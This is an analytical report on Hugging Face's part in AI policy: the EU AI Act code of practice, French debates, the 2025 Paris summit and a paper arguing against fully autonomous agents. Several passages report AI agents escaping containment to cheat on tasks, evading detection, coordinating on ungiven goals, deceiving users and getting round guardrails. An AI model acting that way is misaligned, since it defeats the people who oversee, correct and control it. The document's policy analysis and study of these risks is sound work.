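The final code kept loss of control as a systemic risk. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), it is one of four risks that need particular attention, alongside CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society. Hugging Face therefore lost its main argument, although the final code covers more kinds of harm than the drafts Hugging Face criticised.

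### AlgorithmWatch's alternative

AlgorithmWatch also wants more attention for present harms, but it does not call loss of control science fiction. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously. They object to focusing solely on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities, and to treating it as inevitable. Campaigners for a pause could agree that AGI is not inevitable, since a pause makes sense only if people can choose not to build it.

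Loi and colleagues chiefly criticise the arithmetic of longtermism, in which multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live outweighs any present concern. They object that the 1% is an expert's opinion, not a frequency observed over many trials, and that the calculation leaves out rights, which people do not normally trade for a large enough benefit elsewhere. They also suggest that longtermists may overlook complicated causes of existential risk. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracy and leave societies unable to cooperate against an existential threat. They acknowledge that showing that longtermists have this bias would take empirical research.

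The objection to astronomical numbers is sound, but even counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 80 million lives. The probability is only a judgement, but a regulator has to make that judgement when it decides what its staff should test. AlgorithmWatch's position has still held up better than Hugging Face's, because it does not depend on a prediction about what AI cannot do. It is also compatible with the final code, under which companies must consider both fundamental rights and loss of control.

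### Enforcement and amendment in 2026

The duties for model makers began on 2 August 2025, though the European Commission gives makers of models already on the market, such as BLOOM, until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before these powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

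The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The letter calls attacks by AI systems on European computers "loss-of-control incidents" and asks for full enforcement.

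In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment kept the open-source exemption and the 10^25 threshold. But it delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which cover many present harms such as discrimination in hiring, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Meanwhile, the rules on the most powerful models were taking effect on schedule.

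A supporter of the distraction argument could cite that contrast, but the EU attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The same amendment introduced the December ban on tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and those whose makers could foresee such use but didn't take reasonable precautions.

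The AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not extend to banned practices, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 2*. The amendment does allow for the limits on people who publish weights, who can correct less afterwards than someone who runs a website. Because it covers open-source tools, the ban is especially relevant to Spaces, where AI Forensics found tools that undressed people on request. Its effect there will depend largely on whether regulators hold Hugging Face or the user who built a Space responsible.

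### Influence in Brussels

Parliament's draft already protected open components and public repositories when the joint paper asked negotiators to keep and improve those passages. Parliament had also proposed the AI Office, so Hugging Face cannot take credit for everything it liked in the Act.

The two levels of duties are more likely to reflect the paper's influence, because it had suggested a threshold, whereas Parliament applied the same rules to every foundation model. However, France, Germany and Italy, which had far more leverage than the six organisations behind the paper, pressed late in the negotiations to replace binding rules for such models with self-regulation. The French developer Mistral also lobbied for lighter treatment.

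Other groups also made Hugging Face's arguments about the code. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group that sells no models, called loss of control "quite fuzzily conceptualised" in CDT (2024), so commercial interest alone does not explain that objection. The objection did not prevail. ACM EuropeTPC (2024), a computing society's policy committee, asked the drafters to remove automated AI research from the list, and they later did. Wider coverage of fundamental rights had stronger advocates. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), people who had negotiated the Act protested that assessing risks to rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary". CDT's *Joint Letter CSO CoP* (2025) made a similar complaint on behalf of civil society groups.

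The company's influence is easiest to trace in the guidance developers use to follow the law. Linux Foundation Europe built its guidance on an earlier guide by Bruna Trevelin, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and Jernite of Hugging Face. In August 2025 the company published another guide, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, with an interactive tool that helps people find out whether they count as a model's provider and what duties they have.

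## 2023 to 2026: Hugging Face researchers in French-language debate

Giada Pistilli works in Paris, and Sasha Luccioni trained in Montréal and later founded her firm there. When Pistilli spoke to French officials, she focused on public services, languages and moral philosophy, and did not raise human extinction. Luccioni has dismissed extinction warnings, although her former supervisor, Yoshua Bengio, became one of the best-known people to give them.

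### Pistilli at Paris City Hall

On 24 April 2024, a month after completing her doctorate, Pistilli spoke at the eighth hearing that the City of Paris held while deciding how to use AI in its own services. According to the minutes, Ville de Paris' *L'IA et l'éthique* (2024), she introduced Hugging Face as a "Franco-American" company whose platform is both an intermediary and an amplifier, and so "cannot host just anything". She described its approach as "ethical openness", the phrase the company had used with the British Parliament, and said that people who release an open model remain responsible for it.

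Her example was a program that detects abuse on social networks. Its developers have to train it on racist and homophobic text, which somebody has to store. The owner of a model that could produce such text can ask users for personal details before giving them access. For image generators, she said, Hugging Face had built a separate model that looks for child sexual abuse or violence and returns a black picture instead. Two years later, AI Forensics found that only 3% of popular Spaces checked their output for explicit content, so the tool apparently did not spread far. Pistilli also told the city that she worked with the legal team on the company's moderation guidelines, though that does not mean she controlled how well staff enforced them.

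Much of Pistilli's advice concerned chatbots that answer citizens' questions. The French government had made an announcement about Albert, its AI system for public services, the day before. Pistilli had worked on a chatbot for 60,000 people around Dax, in the south-west. She said her experience of such projects had not been very positive, because their makers paid too little attention to the effects of mistakes. A chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours for a swimming pool causes some annoyance, but one that gives the wrong hours for a polling station could stop someone from voting. Officials and citizens also used the same words differently, and staff needed time to correct the system. She warned against letting officials avoid responsibility by telling people that the machine had refused their benefits.

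Pistilli spoke of "very concrete risks" that exist today, such as false answers and bias. She didn't mention extinction, but this is weak evidence of her views on it, because nobody asked her and a city can do little about superintelligence. She did say that more companies want to think about ethics before something negative, "or even catastrophic", happens, and people worried about extinction reason in the same way.

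Hugging Face's American filings emphasize national leadership and the freedom to publish weights. In Paris, Pistilli instead complained that universities lack the money for large experiments, and said she was trying to fight the dominance of English in AI. The difference probably has more to do with the audience than the language. The other speaker, Éric Salobir of the Human Technology Foundation, spoke more about digital sovereignty, a frequent theme in French politics. He described a large French company that ran some of its AI on proprietary models on servers in France to keep full strategic control. His example counts against the assumption that a country needs open models to be independent.

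Pistilli made a more typically French argument about the Chinese company DeepSeek in an interview with Philonomist, a French philosophy magazine. Summarising the interview on Bluesky, she called DeepSeek "a pony in the land of unicorns" and argued that the chip embargo had forced it to optimise, which led to more frugal AI. This is plausible for a single model, though rebound effects could still increase AI's total consumption.

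### Ethics as a practice

Pistilli's interest in how people with different values can make decisions together predates her job at Hugging Face. According to her résumé, she wrote her master's dissertation on AI and participatory democracy and her doctoral thesis on the ethics of conversational AI. On her website, she describes her work as comparing ethical frameworks and applying them to machine learning. *Good corporations, AI ethics and value pluralism with Giada Pistilli*, an interview on the podcast The Good Robot, presents value pluralism as building AI according to the values of different groups.

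At City Hall, Pistilli explained that people drawing up an ethical charter can look for consensus, or they can follow "discourse ethics" and give everyone the same time to speak. The term comes from German philosophers, chiefly Jürgen Habermas, who held that a rule is justified only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free and equal discussion. Habermas wanted the discussion to aim at agreement, but Pistilli uses the term more loosely and offers equal speaking time as an alternative to agreement.

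She told the city that a charter is the beginning of a project, and that values people cannot apply have "no value". She compared the charter to the roots of a tree and the more practical documents that follow to its branches. BigScience worked this way, with a charter whose drafting she coordinated, a licence and technical documentation. In her view, the people involved should return to the charter after six months or a year and change it if necessary. She distrusts anyone who promises to remove bias from AI, because a system that stops promoting one point of view will favour another. She also judges by results, and criticised Google's Gemini for producing absurd historical pictures in a well-meant attempt at diversity.

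Salobir identified a problem that Pistilli's account does not resolve. Nobody wants a biased or secretive system, he said, so people disagree mostly about which value comes first. He recalled a Canadian bill to criminalise prostitution, which some women's groups supported because they put dignity first and others opposed because they put freedom first. BigScience's charter likewise did not settle whether openness or responsibility comes first. Equal speaking time makes such a decision fairer, but someone must still choose between the values.

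Pistilli also uses the term "AI safety" differently from people who worry about extinction. In a post on her company profile, she wrote that one of the hardest problems in AI safety is how to protect people from harm "without undermining their agency", and that the safeguards in conversational systems can feel paternalistic. An alignment researcher would more often use the term to mean keeping a powerful system under human control. Both uses are reasonable, but a law or budget for "AI safety" could serve one purpose and neglect the other.

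Pistilli's method suits a city chatbot, because staff can collect complaints, correct the answers and revise the charter. It suits a superintelligence much less well, since a loss of control might leave nobody able to hold the next review. But how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable is partly a question of values, and a few companies now answer it for everyone. Her method would give the other people affected a say, though it couldn't determine how large the risk is.

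### Luccioni and Bengio

Luccioni received her doctorate from the Université du Québec à Montréal in 2018 and was later a postdoctoral researcher at Mila under Bengio, working mainly on climate and environmental uses of AI, according to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Sasha Luccioni*. In March 2023, the two publicly took opposite sides on the pause letter. Mila (2023) announced in a French press release that Bengio had signed it, while Luccioni, by then at Hugging Face, dismissed it as misdirection.

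Bengio does not dismiss the harms that concern her. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends books on racism and inequality in technology, mentions his work with the United Nations on AI and human rights, and proposes a single regulatory framework for all of AI's harms and risks. Obsolete's introduction to an interview with him reports that he considers the choice between AI ethics and AI safety a false one, but acknowledges that many people who work on extinction risk pay little attention to present harms.

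Bengio shows that one person can take both concerns seriously. His proposal does less to address the complaint about limited attention, because a regulator with one framework must still decide how many staff test for discrimination and how many for dangerous capabilities. Luccioni could support his framework and still disagree with him about the staffing.

Their deeper disagreement is about uncertainty. In her TED talk, Luccioni treated it as a reason to work on harms that people can measure now. Bengio also stresses uncertainty. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he asks how rational colleagues who share humanist values can disagree so strongly about extinction, and calls for more humility. He wrote the essay after a BBC headline reported that he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he denies saying. Humility supports Bengio's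 conclusion better than Luccioni's, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on prevention.

The two do not seem to have publicly debated extinction with each other. Their disagreement has not prevented cooperation, since Luccioni's new firm is a partner of Mila.

Bengio's view has also changed over time. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" in the past year, because his research pointed to a technical solution to AI's biggest safety risks. The Gates Foundation and funders concerned with existential risk support LawZero, the non-profit he created to develop that solution. By September he was telling the news agency AFP, "We are losing control", according to Boursorama's *« On perd le contrôle », met en garde le pionnier de l'IA* (2026). The statements are compatible, because a solution can exist in the laboratory while companies keep releasing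 systems without it.

Several incidents occurred in the summer between the two interviews, including the break-in at Hugging Face. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post published in English and French on 11 September, Bengio wrote that agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them. These events fall far short of extinction, but they make Luccioni's contrast between present and hypothetical dangers harder to maintain, because AI systems have already done harm of the kind that Bengio's side had predicted.

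### Evidence of influence

A hearing shows that officials wanted to listen to someone. A citation in an official report is stronger evidence of influence if it concerns the person's arguments, and the strongest evidence would be an adopted proposal that few others had made. In France, there is some evidence from hearings but little from such citations or proposals.

After the Paris hearing, deputy mayor Pénélope Komitès called both speakers' remarks extremely inspiring and said the city might set up an ethics committee and write a charter. She had Montpellier's example in mind, though, and Salobir had also recommended a charter. The minutes suggest that nobody studied BigScience's charter very closely, since the project appears in them as "Big Sense" and the footnote to its charter links to that of Bloom, an unrelated ocean-protection charity.

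National authorities have mostly been interested in Hugging Face as a business or a tool. The data-protection authority, CNIL (2024), cites Hugging Face's website and software library alongside GitHub and similar services in a note on open-source AI. A government strategy document from the Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle (2025) lists the company among international AI companies with research or headquarters in France, and values it at €4.3 billion. Neither reference concerns the ethics team's arguments. Hugging Face's list of policy submissions includes none addressed to French authorities.

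HiCue Speakers, an agency that represents Luccioni, reports that a panel of journalists at the Montréal newspaper *La Presse* singled her out in 2023. This is evidence of her public standing in Québec, but only indirect evidence of any effect on policy.

French official opinion was also sceptical of extinction warnings before Pistilli spoke at City Hall. In March 2024 France's Artificial Intelligence Commission wrote in *AI: Our Ambition for France* that an existential threat was "still hypothetical" and could not be "the alpha and omega" of the country's approach. Its recommendations included doubling public research resources for AI and creating an international fund for free and open AI services. Hugging Face would welcome both measures, as would most French computer scientists.

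The commission's reasons also differed from those of Hugging Face's researchers. It worried mainly that France would adopt AI too slowly, whereas Pistilli told the city not to innovate for the sake of innovating. It illustrated its chapter on fear of AI with an anti-electricity drawing from 1900, and warned that France could decline as China did after it turned away from foreign trade and technology. But the commission also considered catastrophic risk, calling for "vigilance" and wanting France to be able to test the most advanced systems. This position has held up better than the company's remark to the EU a year later that loss of control was close to science fiction.

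Parliament's office for evaluating science and technology (OPECST) took a similar line. It met on 28 November 2024 to examine a report on generative AI (*Compte rendu n° 198*, 2024), and its summary states that the technology feeds "irrational anxieties" as much as excessive expectations. At a later hearing recorded by the Assemblée nationale, the opening speaker named jobs, the environment and copyright as the main worries. French scholars were often sceptical too. An essay in the online review La Vie des idées (2025) treats the coming of superintelligence as a "mythology" present in the pause letter. Pajot (2024), writing for the French Institute of International Relations, lists human extinction among the stories that shape AI policy and that readers need to decode.

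Pistilli and her colleagues may therefore have found a ready audience rather than created one. Canada had sceptics too, though Bengio's prominence made opinion there more divided. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?*, Snyder (2023) quotes Nicole Janssen of AltaML, an AI company with an office in Edmonton, who found the extinction statement "so outlandish" that she paid it little attention when she first saw it. Her scepticism didn't depend on Hugging Face, whose researchers can plausibly claim at most to have given existing sceptics better examples and some measurements.

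### Coverage after July 2026

French-language media discussed loss of control more after the break-in at Hugging Face. Bengio's warning to AFP appeared on 16 September. Three days later, Van Dyk (2026) reported for the Québec outlet Noovo Info, in *Un des pionniers de l’IA dit qu’il est temps de «se réveiller»*, that leading figures in the field were issuing new warnings about an existential threat. On 4 December, the French Senate's television channel broadcast an interview with Laurence Devillers, a professor of AI at the Sorbonne, which Jourdin (2026) introduces in *« Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs »* by asking whether AI can escape its creators. The French parliament's science office had written of irrational anxieties two years earlier.

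A few prominent articles are not enough to show how far opinion moved, and the change began before July. That spring, the French magazine Le Grand Continent had published an annotated interview with the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who said that people were creating something capable of replacing or even destroying them. Bengio had been giving such warnings since 2023, so his interviews reflect a shift in what editors thought urgent more than in his own beliefs. In the introduction to the Devillers interview, Jourdin also asks who will hold power in a world dominated by AI, a question that Luccioni or Pistilli could equally have raised.

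## February 2025: the Paris AI Action Summit

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series of international meetings on AI, and the first at which political leaders spoke far more about opportunity than about catastrophe. Hugging Face showed two energy projects there, and the final declaration matched many of the company's requests.

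### From safety to action

The first meeting, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, ended with a declaration warning of "catastrophic" harm and of problems keeping AI under control. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks before the Paris meeting. Kahn (2025), in *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue sign open letter*, describes both meetings as mainly about extinction and other catastrophes.

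Britain had limited its summit to about 100 people, but France invited more than 1,000, from over 100 countries, and dropped the word "safety" from the name. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, explained that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so holds people back (Neuillé, 2025, *From Safety To Action*). Her team organised the work under five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and global governance.

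In its *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the French government promised that participants would take stock of the companies' safety commitments. But *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the programme included no follow-up from those companies. The programme also gave little prominence to the International AI Safety Report, coordinated by Yoshua Bengio, and banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". People who wanted to discuss losing control of AI did so at side events.

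French officials still supported work on AI safety, though they did not make it a subject for heads of government. France had issued a joint declaration with China in May 2024 that covered existential risk, and a week before the summit it announced its own equivalent of an AI safety institute. The government also chose 35 technical projects to promote at the summit, including one from Apollo Research that tested whether the most capable language models could deceive people.

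### What Hugging Face did in Paris

The French government's *AI Action Summit* (2024) announced the 35 projects on 12 December, including two from Hugging Face. One was the AI Energy Score, Sasha Luccioni's rating of how much electricity models use. Its partners were Salesforce, Cohere, Meta and Carnegie Mellon University. Hugging Face also entered the score in a showcase of about 50 public-interest projects. The company wrote in its application, which appears under Paris Peace Forum's *AI Energy Star Ratings* (2025), that acceptance would provide "a global platform to drive adoption of this standard".

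The other project was the Frugal AI Challenge, a competition that Hugging Face ran with the French environment ministry and Data for Good, a French association. Entrants built models for three tasks: finding climate misinformation in radio and television transcripts, spotting early wildfire smoke in camera images, and recognising illegal logging in forest sound recordings. The organisers received 64 entries and judged them on accuracy and energy use, according to Hugging Face's *Announcing the winners of the Frugal AI Challenge*.

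The tasks were well suited to Luccioni's case for small, specialised models. The smoke detector has to run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, in forests with no internet connection, so a large model in a data centre could not do the job. The results therefore offer little guidance on chatbots, whose users want one system for many purposes.

Hugging Face was also a founding member of the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, which France launched with two United Nations agencies. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) counts 91 partners, including Mistral, Mila and Nvidia. Membership evidently required little. Nvidia had not disclosed the emissions from making the chips that trained BLOOM, and the coalition's terms would not have obliged it to.

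Hugging Face had a smaller part in Current AI, a foundation that pays for public datasets, open-source tools and audits. The foundation began with $400 million from the French government, philanthropies and companies, and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, lists Google and Salesforce as "core partners" and Hugging Face as a "supporter", which he takes to mean that it gave less money. Just before the summit, Clément Delangue and nine other entrepreneurs and investors had signed an open letter in favour of such public goods. They asked for shared datasets and for "smaller, open AI models" that do less environmental damage.

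ROOST, a non-profit, launched at the summit with $27 million to give away software that detects and reports child sexual abuse material. Hugging Face is not among its founding partners. ROOST's *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025) names OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox, among others, but also mentions unnamed partners, so Hugging Face may have had a minor role. AI Forensics' findings on Spaces the following year show that it had good reason to want one.

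Maddyness' *Everything you need to know about the AI Action Summit* (2025) listed Delangue among the participants. Luccioni had more speaking engagements. The agenda for Project Syndicate's *AI Action Summit*, an event inside the summit on 10 February, listed her on a panel about sustainable AI with Patrick Pouyanné, the head of the oil company TotalEnergies. The École normale supérieure's programme listed her the next day in a session on democracy and social justice. France 24 interviewed her and used her remark that the "start of everything is transparency" as the headline. She expressed her own views on these occasions, unlike the energy rating and the competition, which were company projects. Hugging Face and OpenAI co-hosted a party at Station F.

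### The declaration

The final declaration, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in full, is short and imposes no obligations. The table compares it with what Hugging Face had asked for or practised.

| Subject | Declaration | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Solutions "focusing on open AI models", within each country's rules | Open weights, and preferably open data, code and methods |
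| Public resources | A platform to support data, models, audits and computing power | Public datasets and computing power for researchers and small firms |
| Competition | Avoid market concentration | Rules and funding that small developers can live with |
| Energy | An observatory with the International Energy Agency (IEA), and a showcase for efficient AI | A standard energy rating for open and closed models |
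| Languages | Linguistic diversity, as one question for global governance | BLOOM, trained on 46 languages |
| Documentation | "Continue the work on AI transparency" | Model cards and disclosure of training data |
| Bias | Human rights and gender equality, but no mention of bias | Tests of how models treat different groups |
| Catastrophic risk | Praise for the earlier summits, and a note of the commitments made there | No request for more |

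The two agree most closely on measures that required governments only to spend money or express support, and least on those that would have required companies to act, such as by publishing their energy use or describing their training data. The governments mentioned neither extinction nor loss of control. The only specific danger they promised to keep addressing was AI's threat to "information integrity", which mainly means disinformation.

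Hugging Face made several of the same requests to the White House in March 2025, although the United States had just refused to sign the Paris text. This time the company argued that good policy would keep AI development "aligned with American values" (Hugging Face, 2025).

### Who signed, and who refused

Canada's copy of the summit statement lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. Climate Action gives a later count of 61 countries, plus the same two bodies. China and India both signed. Only 29 parties had signed at the Bletchley summit, and 11 at the Seoul summit.

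The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. The US government gave no exact explanation, according to Euronews (2025), but *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI "will not be won by handwringing about safety".

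The British government thought the text was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security. According to eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*, a British minister denied that Britain was siding with the Americans. His denial is believable, at least on the environment, because Britain supported the sustainability coalition launched the same week.

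### Two kinds of disappointment

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wrote in a statement that AI might match "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. He wanted democracies to keep their lead in AI, and governments to track its effects on jobs. He also asked governments to make companies' safety plans transparent and to have outsiders test whether models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or act autonomously in dangerous ways. He added that Anthropic's research had shown that models could deceive users and pursue unintended goals after seemingly innocuous training.

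Amodei had a commercial interest in some of this, since limits on Chinese access to chips would hold back his competitors. Bengio, who had no such interest, made the same complaint about risk. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) quotes him as writing that leaders needed to take AI's major risks "much more seriously". The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, urged countries not to sign. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that Paris had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley.

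Supporters of the change gave two main reasons. The first was that openness is essential to safety. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had objected to Bletchley's treatment of open-source AI as a risk, and in *Paris AI Action Summit* it welcomed a growing recognition of this point. The second was that speculative dangers had always drawn attention from "real and urgent" ones, as MacCarthy (2025) argued in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*. However, his list of real dangers begins with amateurs using AI to make chemical or biological weapons. A month later, Hugging Face asked the EU to make assessment of that risk optional, which shows that people who welcomed the end of extinction talk could still disagree about what should replace it.

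The summit was also a rough test of the distraction argument, because extinction had almost disappeared from the official agenda. If it had been crowding out present harms, those harms should now have received more attention. Some did. Energy was on the agenda of an AI summit for the first time, jobs had their own theme, and Current AI had substantial funding. But David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Euronews that the declaration did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms". Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, welcomed Current AI on behalf of AlgorithmWatch but dismissed the sustainability coalition as window-dressing because its members accepted no enforceable duties. Kak and Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, an American research group, complained in *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* that the race between countries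 was about to eclipse the public interest.

Commercial opportunity gained the most from the summit. France announced more than €109 billion of investment, over 250 times Current AI's initial fund. OpenAI executives told Axios that in private meetings government leaders cared more about building data centres than about safety. The comparison is imperfect, since investors would not otherwise have given those billions to auditors, and a new American administration had since changed the politics. Still, it suggests that economic growth was the main competitor to present harms for leaders' attention in Paris.

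### Whether Hugging Face shaped the agenda

The dates suggest that Hugging Face fitted an agenda the French government had already chosen. In March 2024 a national commission that Bouverot co-chaired had recommended an international fund for open AI, similar to what became Current AI. France published a voluntary standard for frugal AI that June, and a working group on public-interest AI began meeting the same month. The government announced Hugging Face's two projects in December.

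France also had its own reasons for taking up each theme. Its press kit presents Hugging Face and Mistral as national champions, so praise for open models promoted French industry. Macron used concern about energy to advertise the country's nuclear power stations, with the slogan "Plug, baby, plug". More than 700 people took part in the preparatory groups. If Hugging Face's staff were among them, that would show they had access to the process, but not that they influenced it.

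Hugging Face supplied the energy rating and the competition, which gave officials more working examples of frugal AI to show, and Luccioni's earlier measurements had helped make the topic credible. These contributions do not show that the company persuaded France to change the summit's focus.

### After Paris

Some of the initiatives lasted. A new edition of the AI Energy Score came out in December 2025. In June 2026 ROOST formed a partnership with Mila, and in July they released an early version of an open-source tool that stops chatbots from encouraging young people to kill themselves (Mila (2026)). The tool addresses a present harm, although Mila's founder is well known for warning about extinction. It is much less clear whether the sustainability coalition changed what any of its members did, or whether Current AI came close to raising $2.5 billion.

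Within days of the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. India kept to the direction France had set, at least in name and themes, when it called its February 2026 meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit and organised it around people, planet and progress.

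## 2025: the case against fully autonomous agents and against AGI as a goal

In February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh contributed to two papers on the direction of AI development. One argues that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, AI systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. The other argues that researchers should stop treating artificial general intelligence (AGI) as their main goal. In March, Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's chief scientist, wrote on his personal website that current methods would produce obedient students, not original scientists. All three texts express their writers' own views, not company policy.

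### Five levels of autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli begin by objecting that companies use "agent" both for programs that answer a single prompt and for programs that work through a long job alone, so buyers can't tell how much control they are giving up. They therefore sort systems into five levels, according to which decisions the developer leaves to the model. They illustrate each level with a line of code, which the table replaces with an everyday example.

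| Level | What the model decides | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | A program that summarises an email and displays the summary |
| Router | Which of several paths the program takes | A helpline that passes a message to billing or to repairs |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what details | An assistant that puts a meeting in a calendar on request |
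| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | A travel assistant that compares flights, checks a diary and books a hotel |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | An assistant that, told to cut household bills, writes programs to log in to accounts and switch suppliers |

Up to the fourth level, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can block some dangers in advance, for instance by preventing the agent from contacting third parties. At the fifth level, an agent can write its own tools, including ones that nobody planned for.

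Hugging Face's free library for building agents is called smolagents. The paper's five levels are adapted from the December 2024 post that introduced it, which Wolf co-wrote. Agents built with smolagents usually act by writing and running short programs, which by the table alone would put them at the top level. But the paper's fuller definition covers only code that goes "beyond predefined constraints", and smolagents restricts what the programs may do and lets developers run them in a sealed-off environment. So whether an agent counts as fully autonomous depends on how well its restrictions hold, which is hard to know beforehand. For example, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment in July 2026.

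The top two levels are also close together. A developer who gives a multi-step agent one very general tool, such as a command line, lets it do almost anything the computer can do.

### Fourteen values

To find out what people gain and lose at each level, the four researchers collected claims about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They grouped the claims under 14 values and judged how increasing autonomy affects each value. These are their entries for three of the values, shortened.

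| Level | Safety | Privacy | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Clear limits and full human oversight | Strictly limited access to data | People can check every output |
| Router | Few possible actions, with contained risks | Several data sources, all logged | People can check each choice of path |
| Tool call | Tools may combine in harmful ways | Tools may combine data unexpectedly | Tools may together produce convincing falsehoods |
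| Multi-step agent | Nobody can predict how all the steps interact | Detailed profiles of users build up over time | Truth becomes less clear with each step |
| Fully autonomous agent | No limit on harmful actions | Unrestricted access and sharing | No way to tell truth from fiction |

Some risks, such as false answers and bias, come from the underlying language model and exist at every level of autonomy. Autonomy makes many of them worse, because an early mistake affects each later step. Failures of one value also damage others. If a criminal hijacks an agent to obtain confidential files, the victim may lose money and reputation, and the criminal may use the files to find more people to attack.

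The four did no experiments, and their entries for the top level are too absolute. For example, an agent that writes its own programs can still leave a record that people can read afterwards. They also conclude that fully autonomous agents have "no clear benefit", although their detailed table lists the most automation possible and potential breakthroughs on climate as benefits of such agents. Their review supports a weaker claim, that the risks at the top level probably outweigh the benefits.

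Their best argument comes from nuclear history. In 1980 American warning computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people averted disaster by comparing different warning systems and finding the error. This is a strong reason to keep a person in charge wherever a mistake can't be undone, but a much weaker reason to forbid an agent from switching someone's electricity supplier, where a mistake can be fixed with a phone call and a little money. The evidence supports a ban limited to irreversible actions more directly than the general ban in the title.

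### Ceding control and losing it

Less than two years after Luccioni called warnings of extinction a misdirection and Mitchell criticised the pause letter, both signed a paper that lists loss of control outside "human-set guardrails" as a risk that increases with autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues also compare the way safe-looking steps can add up to harm with two ideas from the literature on extinction. Instrumental convergence is the theory that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary machine that, told to make paperclips, uses up everything people need. The comparison is loose, because steps can combine harmfully by accident, whereas both ideas concern a system that pursues its goal competently.

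Still, the two worries differ. The paper's typical victim is a person whose bank account an agent empties, and the agent need not be clever to do it. The paper also describes people *ceding* control, which a company or a user chooses to do and can be held responsible for. This fits the objection Mitchell and her co-authors made to the pause letter in 2023, that harm comes from the people and companies deploying automated systems.

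The paper's practical demands are closer to those of existential-risk advocates than the language suggests. In one respect they go further than the pause letter, which called for a six-month halt, because the paper opposes building fully autonomous agents at all. It also calls for new methods to verify that agents cannot override the limits people set, which many alignment researchers would recognise as part of their own job. On AGI, the four researchers say that if anyone develops it, "humans should always maintain some level of control".

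That sentence rests on the assumption that people can keep control if they decide to. Someone worried about extinction would disagree, because a capable system might mislead the person who approves its actions. The four touch on this problem when they ask whether an agent might design a process that gets round a guardrail. They also doubt that AI agents have agency in the philosophical sense, since nobody has shown that such agents have beliefs or desires, but a program that gets round a guardrail does the same damage with or without them.

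Hugging Face did not adopt the paper's view of the danger. In a March 2025 filing, it told the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice that loss of control was closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. Part of the difference may be that the filing dealt with models, while the paper dealt with products built from them. But if the company had agreed with its four researchers, it would have had good reason to ask for a narrower definition of the risk instead of opposing its place on the compulsory list.

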